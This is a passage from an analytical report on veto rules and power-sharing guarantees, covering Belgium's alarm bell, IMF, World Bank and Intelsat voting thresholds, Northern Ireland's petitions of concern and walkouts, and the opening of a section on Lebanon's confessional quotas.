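In those talks, the parties agreed in 2011 to divide the district, which remained in use until 2014, according to *Brussels-Halle-Vilvoorde (Chamber of Representatives constituency)* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The Flemings got the division, which their members could have passed alone if they had been willing to bear the political consequences. The French speakers gave up a district that a simple majority could abolish in return for narrower rights that only a special-majority law can change. Article 63 of the constitution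 now provides for special electoral rules to protect the "legitimate interests" of both language groups in the former province of Brabant, which included Brussels and its suburbs.

### When a delay is enough

In the five-round example from the start of the report, the stronger party gained 25 a round by overriding the guarantee, or 100 over four rounds. If the weaker party could delay the override by one round, the gain would fall to 75. The stronger party would still benefit from overriding, so delay protects the weaker party only if the stronger one has some other reason to compromise.

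In Belgium, Flemish parties cannot form a federal government without French-speaking ministers. The Flemish majority probably held back mainly because it needed these partners, since seven years passed between the Flemish parties' agreement of 2004 and the settlement, far longer than a conflict-of-interest procedure and an alarm bell could have delayed the bill. The formal delays gave the two sides time to negotiate and made it harder for the majority to act before the talks had finished.

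A delay is much less useful when the majority loses nothing by waiting, or when the decision would take away the weaker party's means of reversing it. If a majority moved a language boundary or cut a community's powers, a later parliament might never undo the change. The French speakers therefore have good reason to want a full block on such laws. But a block protects the existing arrangement even when that arrangement works badly, and the party holding the block can demand a concession for lifting it.

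### Why the alarm bell is so rare

The motion of April 2010 is the clearest use of Article 54. According to the Belgian Senate's *Application de l'article 5 de la loi du 3 juillet 1971* (2020), a motion that a Senate committee examined in January and February 2020 came under a different procedure, the "ideological" alarm bell, which protects ideological and philosophical minorities in the community parliaments.

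Deterrence could explain why the procedure is so rarely used, since a majority that expects a motion may drop its bill. The warning of 2004 had an effect without a motion. But Flemish members still voted to divide the district in 2007 and tried again in 2010, so the threat led them to negotiate but not to abandon the plan. The French speakers also had their own reasons not to use the procedure.

The equal cabinet seems to explain more. French-speaking ministers have to agree to a government bill before it reaches parliament, so one that would provoke a motion is unlikely to get that far. This check was missing during both the committee vote on Brussels-Halle-Vilvoorde in November 2007 and the attempt to pass the bill in April 2010. In the first case the parties had not yet formed a government after the June election, and in the second the government had fallen. This fits the explanation,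 but two episodes in a single dispute are thin evidence.

The effect of bargaining between parties is hard to separate from that of the equal cabinet. As Forum of Federations points out, Belgium's parties each belong to a single language community. Since a cabinet needs ministers from both language communities, the parties have to deal with language disputes while they negotiate a coalition, often before anyone has tabled a bill. Belgium has also moved many contentious subjects to the Communities and Regions, so the federal parliament has less to fight over.

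This bargaining may spare parliament some deadlocks, but it makes governments slow to form. Deschouwer and Van Parijs (2009), in *Electoral Engineering*, report that after the election of 10 June 2007 the parties failed several times even to agree on an agenda for talks. A caretaker cabinet under the outgoing prime minister took office only just before the new year. Coalition talks have no deadline like the thirty days that Article 54 gives the cabinet. Deschouwer and Van Parijs argue for a country-wide electoral district, which would give candidates a reason to seek votes from both language groups.

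### The Flemish objection

Flemish critics have objected to these protections from the beginning. In 1970 senators from the Volksunie, a Flemish nationalist party, argued that equal numbers might be acceptable in a full federation, but that a unitary state should reflect the size of each population. They thought French speakers would gain the advantages of federalism while keeping their privileges in a unitary state. The imbalance they objected to was still present in 2010, when French speakers held 41 percent of the seats in the Chamber but were entitled to half the cabinet posts, excluding the prime minister.

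But the Flemings also gained from the 1970 reform. Reuchamps describes it as an exchange in which the Flemish majority gave up some of its power in national politics for the cultural autonomy it had long sought. Dutch speakers, who are a minority in Brussels, also obtained nearly the same protections there, so French speakers could retaliate in Brussels if the Flemish majority overrode the national guarantees. Even on its own terms, the Volksunie's argument is weaker now that Belgium has become a federation.

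Critics can still object that special majorities make further reform too hard. Special majorities also had a purpose besides protecting minorities. In 1970 the government needed the votes of the Liberals, who were in opposition, to revise the constitution. According to Reuchamps, the Liberals wanted the laws implementing the revision to require a two-thirds majority so that the government would keep needing their votes.

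### How firmly the guarantees are entrenched

All three protections remain in the 2025 text of the constitution, but an amendment could remove them without a separate majority in each language group. It needs only two thirds of the votes in each chamber. With the 2010 numbers, 88 Dutch speakers and 12 French speakers could have passed an amendment to Article 4 in the Chamber, although a law under Article 4 would have needed 32 French speakers. If the French group ever shrank to 50, the Dutch group would have the necessary 100 votes on its own. The Senate's fixed seats provide a second barrier. An amendment needs 40 votes there if all 60 senators take part, so even if every Dutch-speaking senator and the German-speaking one voted for it, it would need four French speakers.

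The constitutional lawyers Goossens and Decock wrote in a review of 2020 that Belgium's complex institutions seemed to be reaching their limits, partly because governments took so long to form. They also discussed a proposal for "confederalism", which they thought might amount to dismembering the existing constitution.

The ideological alarm bell is easier to remove, because Parliament created it by ordinary majority in 1971. On 5 December 2025 Prime Minister Bart De Wever's cabinet approved two draft bills to abolish it, according to SPF Chancellerie du Premier Ministre's *Abrogation de la procédure de sonnette d'alarme dans les parlements des Communautés* (2025). The cabinet argued that other legal safeguards now protect ideological and philosophical minorities adequately, and sent the drafts to the Council of State for an opinion. The bills do not affect the language groups' alarm bell,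 because it is in Article 54 of the Constitution and only a constitutional amendment can remove it.

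## Setting voting weights and blocking minorities: the IMF, the World Bank and Intelsat

Bosnia and Belgium give every member of parliament one vote and protect minorities by counting some of the votes separately. Some international organisations instead give members different numbers of votes, usually in proportion to the money they contribute or their use of the organisation. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, and the World Bank, which finances development, both work this way. So did Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States was the largest member of all three, but it needed protection against its own decline because its share of the votes fell in each.

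### Votes and power

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its power to change the result. Suppose A has 50 votes, B has 49 and C has one, and a decision needs 51. A can pass it with either B or C, but B and C together have only 50. B's 49 votes therefore give it no more power than C's single vote, since either member can help pass a decision only by voting with A.

The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures this by counting how often a member's vote turns a losing coalition into a winning one. The example has three winning coalitions: A with B, A with C, and all three together. A is essential to all of them. B is essential only to the first and C only to the second, because when all three vote in favour, A needs just one of the others. That makes five essential votes, of which A has three (60 percent) and B and C have one each (20 percent each).

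| Votes needed | Winning coalitions | A (50 votes) | B (49 votes) | C (1 vote) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | A+B, A+C, A+B+C | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 52 | A+B, A+B+C | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 100 | A+B+C | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Raising the threshold by a single vote leaves C powerless and makes B the equal of A, although nobody's votes have changed.

The index treats every coalition as equally likely, although in practice some members are allies and others never vote together. It also combines the power to pass a decision with the power to block one. A's index falls as the threshold rises, even though A can block a decision alone in every row of the table.

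A higher threshold is still useful to A if A expects its share of the votes to shrink. Suppose A falls to 40 votes and C rises to 11. B and C can now pass a decision without A if it needs 51 votes, but not if it needs 61. In general, a member can block alone when its percentage of the votes is greater than 100 minus the threshold. A large member can therefore lose votes and keep its veto if it gets the threshold raised in time.

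### How the United States kept its veto

Each IMF member has a quota, which sets how much money it commits to the Fund. According to the IMF, the formula that guides quotas gives half the weight to the size of a country's economy and the rest to its openness, economic variability and reserves. A member gets one vote for each 100,000 SDRs (the Fund's unit of account) of its quota, plus an equal share of the "basic votes", which make up 5.502 percent of the total. In 2012, by the IMF's count, this gave the US 421,961 votes and the Pacific island state of Tuvalu 755. Because basic votes favour small members, the US has 17.42 percent of quotas but 16.49 percent of votes, according to Ethiopian Business Review's *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota* (2026).

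Changes to IMF quotas need 85 percent of the total voting power. Amendments to the Fund's founding treaty need the same share, and three-fifths of the member countries must also accept them. The US has enough votes to block either kind of change on its own. Most other decisions need only a majority of the votes cast, so the US can be outvoted on them.

Amendments at both the IMF and the World Bank originally required 80 percent of the votes, so a member needed more than 20 percent to block one alone. The US could do so easily while it had roughly a third of the votes, but its share was falling towards 20 percent. The IMF raised the threshold to 85 percent in 1978, and the World Bank did so in 1989. The International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for investing in private companies, made the same change in 2020 for increases in its capital. Each change lowered the share the US needed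 for a veto from just over 20 percent to just over 15.

The US was a declining leader entrenching its veto. The other members had reason to agree, because the US could refuse a smaller share until they did. Some also wanted a high threshold for themselves. In the 1960s, the countries of the European Common Market had pressed for 85 percent majorities on some IMF decisions, since together they had enough votes to block those decisions under that rule.

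The US has a narrower veto at the World Bank than Fitzgerald (2026) suggests in *US Treasury's Bessent repeats calls for IMF and World Bank to drop*, which describes the US as having an effective veto at both the Bank and the IMF. According to the World Bank's *United States* page, the US had 16.05 percent of the votes in the Bank's main lending arm in April 2026, which is enough to block an amendment. But a capital increase in that arm needs only 75 percent of the votes, so the US would need partners with about nine more percentage points to block one. In the arm that lends to the poorest countries, the US has 9.56 percent and cannot block even an amendment alone.

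### Using the veto on quotas

In December 2010 the IMF's governors agreed on reforms that would give more weight to Brazil, China, Mexico and other emerging economies. Key parts could not take effect without the US, which had still not accepted them by March 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *IMF Reforms* (2014). Congress approved the reforms only in December 2015. The IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendment of the Articles of Agreement* (2017) shows that 149 members with 94.04 percent of the votes had accepted the amendment by January 2016.

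The sixteenth and latest review has followed a similar course. In December 2023 governors with 92.86 percent of the votes approved a 50 percent increase in every member's quota (IMF 2023). The increase cannot take effect until members with at least 85 percent of quotas also consent in writing. By 29 October 2025, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025), 132 members with 72.78 percent of quotas had consented. The US had not, and even if every other member had, the total would have been 82.58 percent, below the 85 percent required.

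Congress, rather than the Treasury, is holding up the increase. A spending bill that passed in early March 2026 left it out, Lawder reported, and in October Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he was still working to win congressional approval, according to IANS's *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'*. The IMF's Executive Board can extend the deadline by an ordinary majority, so the US cannot defeat the proposal just by letting time run out. In May 2026 the board moved the deadline to 15 November, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026). Meanwhile, most of the Fund's lenders have extended older loan agreements to cover the gap, which also means that the US loses little by delaying.

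Even if the increase takes effect, it will not change who can block, because raising every quota by 50 percent leaves the shares as they were. Brazil has called for the seventeenth review to redistribute votes, but the most powerful countries do not want to give up votes, according to *Para FMI, Brasil e Índia não precisam de empréstimos* (2026). It gives the example of Japan, which has 6.47 percent of quotas to China's 6.40 percent, although China's economy is several times larger. Bessent wants a new quota formula before any redistribution. The US voting share is only about 1.5 points above 15 percent, and no redistribution can pass without US consent.

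### Blocking together

Smaller members can also block a quota change if they together hold more than 15 percent of quotas. The figures below use the shares that the IMF published with its list of consents, and Ethiopian Business Review's figure for the US.

| Members | Share of quotas | Enough to block? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 17.42% | Yes |
| France, Germany and the United Kingdom | 14.05% | No |
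| France, Germany and Japan | 16.29% | Yes |
| Brazil, China, India, Russia and South Africa | 14.82% | No |
| The same five and Indonesia | 15.80% | Yes |

A blocking minority of six governments is harder to use than a veto because all six have to agree and keep agreeing. If China or India accepts a side deal, the others no longer have enough votes to block. In the last row, only South Africa could drop out without bringing the group below 15 percent.

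A more basic difficulty for the emerging economies is that they want the shares to change, and blocking a quota increase leaves them as they are. All six countries in the last row had consented to the sixteenth review by October 2025, although it did not increase their shares. Blocking is more useful to members whose economies have grown more slowly than the rest.

The US also influences matters on which it has no veto, in ways that counting votes or coalitions would not measure. According to GZERO Media's *The IMF has survived Trump's hostility toward global institutions* (2026), the Fund scaled back its work on climate and gender under pressure from the Trump administration, and appointed Bessent's former chief of staff to its second-highest post. The administration had already withdrawn the US from 66 other international bodies, which probably made officials at the Fund take its complaints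 more seriously.

### Intelsat's interim rules

Intelsat's founders had to set voting weights in 1964, when communications satellites were new and the US had a large lead in the technology. Western Europe could not build a rival system. The two sides, with Canada, Japan and Australia, signed an interim agreement and promised to negotiate a permanent one later. Comsat, a private company that Congress had created for the purpose, held the American share and managed the system.

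Votes followed each country's expected use of the satellites. The annex to the agreement, in the UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gives the US 61.0 percent. New members would reduce everyone's share in proportion, but their original quotas could not add up to more than 17 percent. The US share could therefore not fall below 83 percent of 61.0, or 50.6 percent. (Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which proposes Intelsat as a model for an international AI project, puts the starting share at 60.1 percent and the minimum at 50.5. The first figure is probably a slip, since 83 percent of 60.1 is less than 50.)

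On ordinary matters, a majority of the votes cast was enough, so the US could decide alone. On fourteen listed matters, including the type of satellite system, budgets, charges, large contracts and launches, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's vote by at least 12.5 points. With the original shares, a decision on these matters needed 73.5 points. The US therefore needed support from other members, who held 39 points between them and could not pass a decision without the US.

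Canada had 3.75 points, Australia 2.75 and Japan 2.0, for a total of 8.5. Even with all three, the US was four points short and needed European votes. Britain had 8.4 points, and France and West Germany had 6.1 each, so any one of them could make up the difference. The Europeans could block a decision together, but only if none of those three sided with the US.

For some of the fourteen matters, the requirement fell from 12.5 points to 8.5 if the committee had not reached a decision after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5, so the US could then go ahead without any European votes if all three agreed. Britain's votes alone would have left it a tenth of a point short. The US had insisted on bringing the three countries into the negotiations as a counterweight to the Europeans.

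The Banzhaf index shows how much the deadline changed. The table treats the Europeans as one bloc, as they were in the negotiations, and Canada, Australia and Japan as another.

| Type of decision | Points needed | US (61.0) | Europe (30.5) | Canada, Australia and Japan (8.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matters | A majority of votes cast | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| The fourteen listed matters | 73.5 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
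| Some of these after 60 days | 69.5 | 60% | 20% | 20% |

For the first 60 days, the US needed Europe's consent, and the consent of the three smaller partners made no difference. After that, the US needed the consent of only one of the two blocs and could choose which. The same change occurs in the example of A, B and C when the threshold drops from 52 to 51.

The lower requirement covered only decisions about the type of system, budgets, contracts and launches for the first satellites and the initial global network. The US therefore knew that the Europeans could not block the network permanently. The requirement stayed at 12.5 points for charges, technical standards and the committee's own rules, however long a dispute lasted. The Europeans also could not stop a meeting by staying away, as a few delegates can in Bosnia's House of Peoples. The quorum was the largest vote plus 8.5 points,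 so the US and its three partners could meet without them.

Europe's position also weakened as countries from other regions joined. If non-European newcomers took 5 percent, the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan would shrink to about 8.1 points, but the US could add the newcomers' 5 points and reach 13.1 without any European support. The drafters had fixed the requirement at 12.5 points while letting the shares move, so a modest enlargement could end Europe's collective veto.

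### When nobody votes against

The agreement required the committee to seek unanimity before voting, and according to Forethought most of its decisions were unanimous. This shows that the US did not routinely outvote its partners, but the voting rules may still have mattered, because members who know how a vote would end have little reason to insist on one. The Europeans might have accepted an American plan because they expected to lose after 60 days, and the US might have softened a plan because it could not find the 12.5 points it needed. Both decisions would have been recorded as unanimous.

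To tell the two apart, a historian would need the proposals that members withdrew or rewrote before the committee decided, because the final tally cannot show who gave way.

### Why the United States accepted a cap

The permanent agreements took effect in February 1973. They capped the US at 40 percent of the votes, however much it used the system, and moved management from Comsat to Intelsat by 1979. Substantive decisions now needed the support of at least four board members with two-thirds of the votes between them. The US could still keep the others from reaching two-thirds, but a decision could also pass if all but three board members supported it, regardless of their share of the votes. The US therefore needed three other members on its side to block a proposal.

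The US made this concession partly because it had already received something in return. In 1964, all parties expected its technological lead to shrink. According to Forethought, American negotiators offered a later renegotiation in exchange for control at the start, and tried to make the interim period as long as possible. Early control was especially valuable because the first decisions would be hard to reverse. The US wanted and got satellites in a fixed position above the equator, which could serve poor countries with cheaper ground stations. By the time the cap took effect, the network had covered the world for more than three years.

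The US also needed other countries to build ground stations or let Americans build them. These countries had a say in which radio frequencies were available, through an international body in which each country had one vote. One of Washington's main aims was to win goodwill in its rivalry with the Soviet Union, and a system it openly dominated would have been less useful for that.

The cap was also less of a defeat for the US than the fall from 61 to 40 percent suggests. In a paper of October 1967, included in *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969*, the US proposed that no member should have more than 50 percent of the votes and that substantive decisions should need two-thirds. At 50 percent, it would have needed another 16.7 points to pass a decision, more than under the interim rules. The US also proposed tying votes to actual use of the satellites, and it expected the fixed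 shares of 1964 to be well out of line with use by 1969. When the conference opened 16 months later, the Americans were therefore bargaining over the size of a reduction they had already offered.

The US could have stalled, because the interim agreement had no sunset clause. It set 1 January 1970 as the target for its replacement but stayed in force until the new agreements were ready three years later, and the US kept its majority during that time. But the Europeans' position was improving as their own space industry developed, so waiting was likely to bring the US worse terms. The Europeans could therefore rely fairly safely on the promise of 1964, since they were weak when they accepted it and expected to be stronger when it was to be carried out. A party that expects to decline would have less bargaining power by the time it had to enforce such a promise.

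## Planning for deadlock and walkouts: Northern Ireland

Intelsat's members missed their target date for a permanent agreement, so the interim rules stayed in force, which suited the United States. The designers of a veto have to work out in advance what happens if the parties can't agree, and who would prefer that to a compromise. The old rule may continue, a fallback may take effect, or an outsider may take over. All three have happened in Northern Ireland, and the value of its vetoes has depended on which one applied.

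Unionists, who are mostly Protestant, want Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, who are mostly Catholic, want a united Ireland. Unionists controlled a regional parliament at Stormont, in Belfast, from 1921 to 1972. In the 1920s they replaced proportional representation in local elections with first past the post, which helped secure their dominance, according to Lisa Claire Whitten's 2023 paper for the Institute for Government. The Good Friday Agreement of 1998 followed 30 years of conflict that killed more than 3,500 people. It created an Assembly and a power-sharing cabinet, the Executive, in which nationalists would be protected from a unionist majority. Unionists now need the same protection because they no longer have a majority in the Assembly, and the nationalist party Sinn Féin has held the post of First Minister since February 2024.

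### Two ways to pass a cross-community vote

Members of the Assembly designate themselves as unionist, nationalist or other. A simple majority is enough for most decisions, but a few, including the budget and the election of the Speaker, always need cross-community support. UK Parliament defined this in 1998 as meeting either of two tests:

- Parallel consent: a majority of the members voting, a majority of the unionists voting and a majority of the nationalists voting.
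- Weighted majority: 60 percent of the members voting, 40 percent of the unionists voting and 40 percent of the nationalists voting.

Imagine an Assembly of 90 with 36 unionists, 36 nationalists and 18 others, all of whom vote.

| | Unionists in favour | Nationalists in favour | Others in favour | Total | Parallel consent | Weighted majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill A | 15 (42%) | 36 (100%) | 18 | 69 (77%) | Fails | Passes |
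| Bill B | 19 (53%) | 19 (53%) | 8 | 46 (51%) | Passes | Fails |

Both bills become law because each has to pass only one test, whereas Belgium's special-majority laws have to meet all their conditions. The weighted majority makes it harder for half a community to block a popular bill. Under parallel consent alone, 18 unionists could have stopped Bill A. With both tests available, it takes 22, because 15 of the 36 unionist votes are enough to reach 40 percent.

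### The petition of concern

On any other matter, 30 members could demand a cross-community vote by signing a petition of concern. They did not have to give a reason, unlike Belgian members who sound the alarm bell, and no court could rule the subject unsuitable, as one can in Bosnia.

The 30 signatories may belong to any party or community, although the vote that follows protects two named groups. According to The Irish News (2017), the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) had been the only party with enough seats to petition alone, but it lost that ability when the 2017 election to a smaller Assembly reduced it from 38 of 108 seats to 28 of 90. If a community fell below 30 members, it would also need signatures from outside before it could use its guaranteed place in the vote.

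Members rarely used the petition at first. McCulloch (2017), in *The Use and Abuse of Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Systems*, counts seven petitions before the Assembly's long suspension in the early 2000s, 33 in the 2007 to 2011 term and 118 in the 2011 to 2016 term. The DUP signed more than 70 of the 118.

McCulloch sorted the subjects of that last term's petitions. About 70 percent were matters that a closed list of vital interests would usually cover, such as an Irish-language school or the Union flag on driving licences. Another 12 percent concerned equality or welfare without a specifically unionist or nationalist side. She found the remaining 18 percent questionable. They included petitions by the DUP and Sinn Féin to prevent investigations of their own members, and a DUP petition about tax relief for amateur sports clubs.

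She concluded that critics had overstated the abuse, but she calculated her percentages by subject, not by petition. A single welfare bill counts as one subject, although it attracted 46 petitions from the DUP and two from Sinn Féin and its allies, about two fifths of the term's total. She also pointed out that the Assembly had passed only eight fewer laws over the same period than the Scottish Parliament, which has no such veto. That is some evidence against general paralysis, but it does not show which bills ministers never introduced because they expected a petition.

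Same-sex marriage was the best-known case. In November 2015 members voted for it by 53 to 52, according to The Detail's *Stormont's petition of concern used 115 times in five years*, but a DUP petition defeated the motion. An article in The Conversation argued that the question concerned sexuality, not the vital interests of either community. A DUP member told McCulloch that traditional marriage was a vital interest for most people in both communities.

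A closed list of subjects would have settled that argument, but McCulloch thought it might miss some, such as the A5, a planned road to improve the link between Derry and Dublin. Both sides petitioned over the road in 2011, although it looks like ordinary infrastructure. She preferred to leave the subject open, require signatories to explain the harm they feared, and set the threshold high enough that parties had to cooperate. Haymond (2020), in *Minority Vetoes in Consociational Legislatures*, recommended a limited list and compulsory mediation instead.

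### What the 2022 reform changed

A 2022 UK law made changes that the parties had agreed two years earlier. A petition now needs signatures from at least two parties, and the Assembly must wait 14 days before it votes.

In June 2026 the DUP used the new procedure against an amendment to raise the age of criminal responsibility from 10 to 14. The DUP reached 30 signatures only when four members of the smaller Ulster Unionist Party signed, according to Head Topics' *Unionist Veto Blocks Plan to Raise Minimum Age of Criminal Responsibility*. The Ulster Unionist leader, Jon Burrows, said the amendment was flawed and belonged in a separate bill. After the 14 days, 32 nationalists and 16 members of the Alliance Party, which is neither unionist nor nationalist, voted for the amendment and 34 unionists voted against it (Slugger O'Toole, *Chambré Weekly Bulletin*, 2026). It won 59 percent of the vote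 but had no unionist support, so it failed both tests. If 14 of the 34 unionists had voted for it, it would have passed by weighted majority.

The reform requires a second party to support a petition, but that party can come from the same community as the first. The DUP had already lost the ability to petition alone in 2017, so the rule mainly prevents it, or any other party, from doing so after winning more seats in a later election.

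The waiting period also created a new way to delay business, since members could start a fresh 14 days by tabling another petition. The Northern Ireland Assembly's *Assembly Committee on Procedures Brings Forward New Procedures on Petitions of Concern* describes rules that a committee proposed in November 2026 to prevent this. An optional paragraph would let signatories attach a statement to their petition. The new rules need cross-community support.

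### When the Executive falls

The First Minister and deputy First Minister have equal powers despite their titles. Claire Hanna, leader of the nationalist SDLP, says in Slugger O'Toole's *SDLP Motion on ‘Equalising’ First Minister titles* (2026) that one "can't order paper clips without the other". The largest party nominates the First Minister, and the largest party in the other main community nominates the deputy. If either resigns, the other loses office too.

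| Period | Cause | Who governed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 February to 30 May 2000 | The Irish Republican Army (IRA) had not begun to disarm, and the unionist First Minister, David Trimble, was threatening to resign | UK ministers |
| One day each in August and September 2001 | Trimble had resigned over disarmament, and London suspended the Assembly to restart the deadline for replacing him | UK ministers |
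| October 2002 to May 2007 | Unionists threatened to leave after police investigated alleged IRA spying at Stormont | UK ministers |
| January 2017 to January 2020 | Sinn Féin's deputy First Minister, Martin McGuinness, resigned over a costly green-heating subsidy | Civil servants, with some laws and budgets from Westminster |
| February 2022 to February 2024 | The DUP's First Minister, Paul Givan, resigned over post-Brexit checks on goods from Great Britain | Caretaker ministers until October 2022, then civil servants |

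The periods without a working Executive add up to almost ten years. In the early ones, the UK government had a standing power to suspend the Assembly and govern directly, but it gave up that power as part of the settlement that restored the Executive in 2007. After McGuinness resigned in 2017, departments had no ministers, and civil servants were unsure how much they could lawfully decide until Westminster passed an act on the subject in 2018.

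Sinn Féin's walkout also left the decision on same-sex marriage to Westminster. The DUP had kept the old marriage law in place for years by petitioning to block votes, but it could petition only while the Assembly was sitting. In July 2019, with no Assembly in session, Westminster provided for same-sex marriage and a more liberal abortion law unless the Executive returned by 21 October. Unionist members reconvened the Assembly on that day to try to stop the abortion changes, but they could not elect a Speaker without nationalist support, and both changes went ahead.

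### A resignation reaches further than a petition

A petition needs 30 members from two parties and stops one decision, whereas a single party can bring down the whole Executive by resigning and keep it down for as long as that party stays away. Resignation works like the quorum boycott in Bosnia, except that the Bosnian state still has a government while the House of Peoples cannot meet.

In the autumn of 2026, unionist parties backed a motion to exclude First Minister Michelle O'Neill, of the nationalist party Sinn Féin, from office for a year. She had joined a protest in Portadown that prevented members of the Orange Order, a Protestant society, from parading down a mainly nationalist road. The motion needed a majority of nationalists as well as unionists, as The Irish Times' *Three unionist parties back motion of no confidence in Michelle O’Neill* (2026) explained, so nationalists could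 block it. But the DUP could remove O'Neill without a vote by withdrawing its own deputy First Minister, Emma Little-Pengelly.

Carla Lockhart, a DUP member of the UK Parliament, demanded a walkout and left the party in November when it refused. The DUP leader, Gavin Robinson, chose a "graduated response", in which Little-Pengelly stopped appearing at official events with O'Neill (The Irish Times' *Carla Lockhart quits DUP ‘with immediate effect’ over party’s response to Drumcree* (2026)). His restraint suggests that walking out also harms the party that does it, since the DUP would have lost its share of office and its petitions.

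### The trade vote of December 2024

The checks that led the DUP to leave in 2022 come from an agreement between the UK and the European Union. The agreement keeps Northern Ireland under many EU rules on goods so that the border with the Republic of Ireland can stay open. The Assembly votes periodically on whether to continue the main trade provisions. A simple majority renews them for four years, or for eight if the vote has cross-community support. Members cannot use a petition of concern in these votes.

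On 10 December 2024 the Assembly renewed the provisions by 48 votes to 36, with no unionist in favour. Unionists objected that the provisions placed a trade border inside the United Kingdom and applied laws that Northern Ireland's voters had no part in making. They argued that this question, above all others, needed the consent of both communities, and that the UK government had removed the safeguard just where it would have helped them. The government replied that international trade is its own responsibility, so the Assembly's usual rules had never covered it. Supporters of the arrangement added that unionists should not be able to end it against the wishes of a majority.

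That last argument depends on what happens when a vote fails. The trade provisions lapse two years after the Assembly refuses to renew them, so a cross-community test would have let unionists end them alone. If the provisions instead continued until the Assembly voted to end them, the same test would have let nationalists keep them. The lack of unionist consent still had a limited effect. It cut the renewal period from eight years to four and required London to commission an independent review.

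### Making a walkout less effective

One remedy is to allow more time. The 2022 law extended the period for filling the joint office after a resignation from a week to as much as 24 weeks, while other ministers stay on as caretakers. In 2022 the caretakers kept their departments running but could not meet as an Executive or agree a budget. The DUP was still boycotting when their time ran out, and Westminster repeatedly postponed the election due to follow. A deadline puts little pressure on a party if its voters support the boycott or if Westminster will extend it.

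Caretaker ministers reduce the harm to the public when a party walks out, but they also reduce the pressure on the other parties to meet its demands. If the remaining ministers had full powers, they could govern without that party indefinitely, and a weaker party that relies on the threat of leaving would lose much of its guarantee.

The drafters can instead make deadlock hurt everyone. If the Executive has not agreed a budget by August, departments can spend no more than 95 percent of the previous year's total. In June 2026 this limit threatened to leave them £930 million short, according to Slugger O'Toole's *Chambré Weekly Bulletin 29/06/2026* (2026). But O'Neill, discussing talks with the Treasury, said such disputes usually end in a one-off cash injection. If the parties expect London to pay, the limit gives them less reason to agree and may encourage them to hold out together.

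Other proposals would take away a single party's power to bring down the Executive. A House of Commons committee suggested in 2023 that two thirds of the Assembly should be able to elect the Speaker and two joint First Ministers from any two parties. The Irish News (2023) noted that the rule for the Speaker would have restored the Assembly during the DUP's boycott. Two thirds of the Assembly's 90 members is 60, so 31 could still block an election. The DUP, with 25 seats at the time, could not have blocked one alone, but unionists together could. They would lose that protection if they fell to 30 seats.

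Transferring nomination rights would keep the guarantee with the community. If the DUP refused to nominate a minister, the next unionist party could do so. In a survey reported by The Irish News, 65 percent of Sinn Féin voters and 51 percent of DUP voters supported such a transfer within the same bloc. But most unionists could then be without representation in a government that counted as having unionist consent, which is also the difficulty with Belgium's equal cabinet.

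The parties that hold this power have been reluctant to discuss it. The Irish News reported that Sinn Féin, DUP and Ulster Unionist members of an Assembly committee refused even to examine its removal. Sinn Féin has since changed its position, and in June 2026 it proposed letting smaller parties take the place of a larger one that left (Emerson, 2026, *Sinn Féin’s plans for Stormont reform are historic. Naturally they’re being ignored*). The SDLP proposed a similar transfer in November. Jonathan Buckley of the DUP had argued in March that a party can walk away from the institutions whatever the rules are. He is right, but the rules determine whether the other parties can carry on without it.

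London could change the law itself, but Alan Whysall of University College London wrote in 2024 that permanent changes by London alone would have questionable legitimacy (cited in McCaffrey, *Assembly & Executive reform*, 2025). Whysall, Conor Kelly and Alan Renwick warned in a 2025 report that reforms undermining the 1998 agreement would be "dangerous" (The Irish Times, *Reforms that undermine Belfast Agreement will be 'dangerous', experts warn*, 2025). In December 2025 the Assembly passed an Alliance motion for institutional reform, but every unionist who voted opposed it (agendaNi, *Support for Assembly reform widespread*).

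### Members who are neither unionist nor nationalist

Alliance's 16 votes for raising the age of criminal responsibility counted towards the overall total but not towards the support required from either community. A party that draws voters from both blocs can therefore win more seats without gaining the protection that unionists and nationalists have.

Whitten proposed counting this third group equally. Under her version of the weighted majority, a measure would need 60 percent support overall and 20 percent in each of the three groups. The third group would gain a veto, but the other two groups' vetoes would be harder to use, because more than 80 percent of a group's members would have to oppose a measure to block it, up from more than 60 percent now.

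Alliance would prefer a weighted majority without designations, and surveys have found strong support for a threshold of 60 percent. The amendment on criminal responsibility would still have failed at that threshold on the votes reported in June 2026, because 48 of 82 is just under 60 percent. But if all 90 members vote, blocking a measure would take 37 votes, and only 34 unionists voted against the amendment. Unionists would have to rely on absences or on votes from outside their community, and more so if their numbers keep falling.

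## Fixing shares of power when populations change: Lebanon

Lebanon's leaders fixed each religious group's share of power in advance, whereas in Northern Ireland each community's share of the Assembly changes with every election. A fixed rule usually reflects the groups' relative size or power, as Sambanis explains in *Power-Sharing and Peace-Building* (2020). The shares stay as agreed even if the groups later grow at different rates. The rule then still protects the group whose share of the population is shrinking, but the faster-growing group has more to gain each year by breaking it.

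### The National Pact and the missing census

Lebanon became independent of France in 1943. That year Bechara El Khoury, from the Maronites, the largest Christian community, and Riad al-Solh, a Sunni Muslim, made an unwritten bargain known as the National Pact. Christians gave up French protection, and Muslims gave up the idea of union with Syria. The president would be a Maronite and the prime minister a Sunni. A convention that soon followed reserved the post of speaker of parliament for a Shiite. Parliament would have six Christian deputies for every five Muslims, with the Druze counted as Muslims.

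Every parliament had a multiple of 11 seats, to keep the ratio of Christians to Muslims at exactly six to five. The one elected in 1972 had 99 seats, 54 for Christians and 45 for Muslims. The ratio was based on a 1932 census that found a narrow Christian majority. Officials had also counted emigrants, most of them Christian, which widened the majority.

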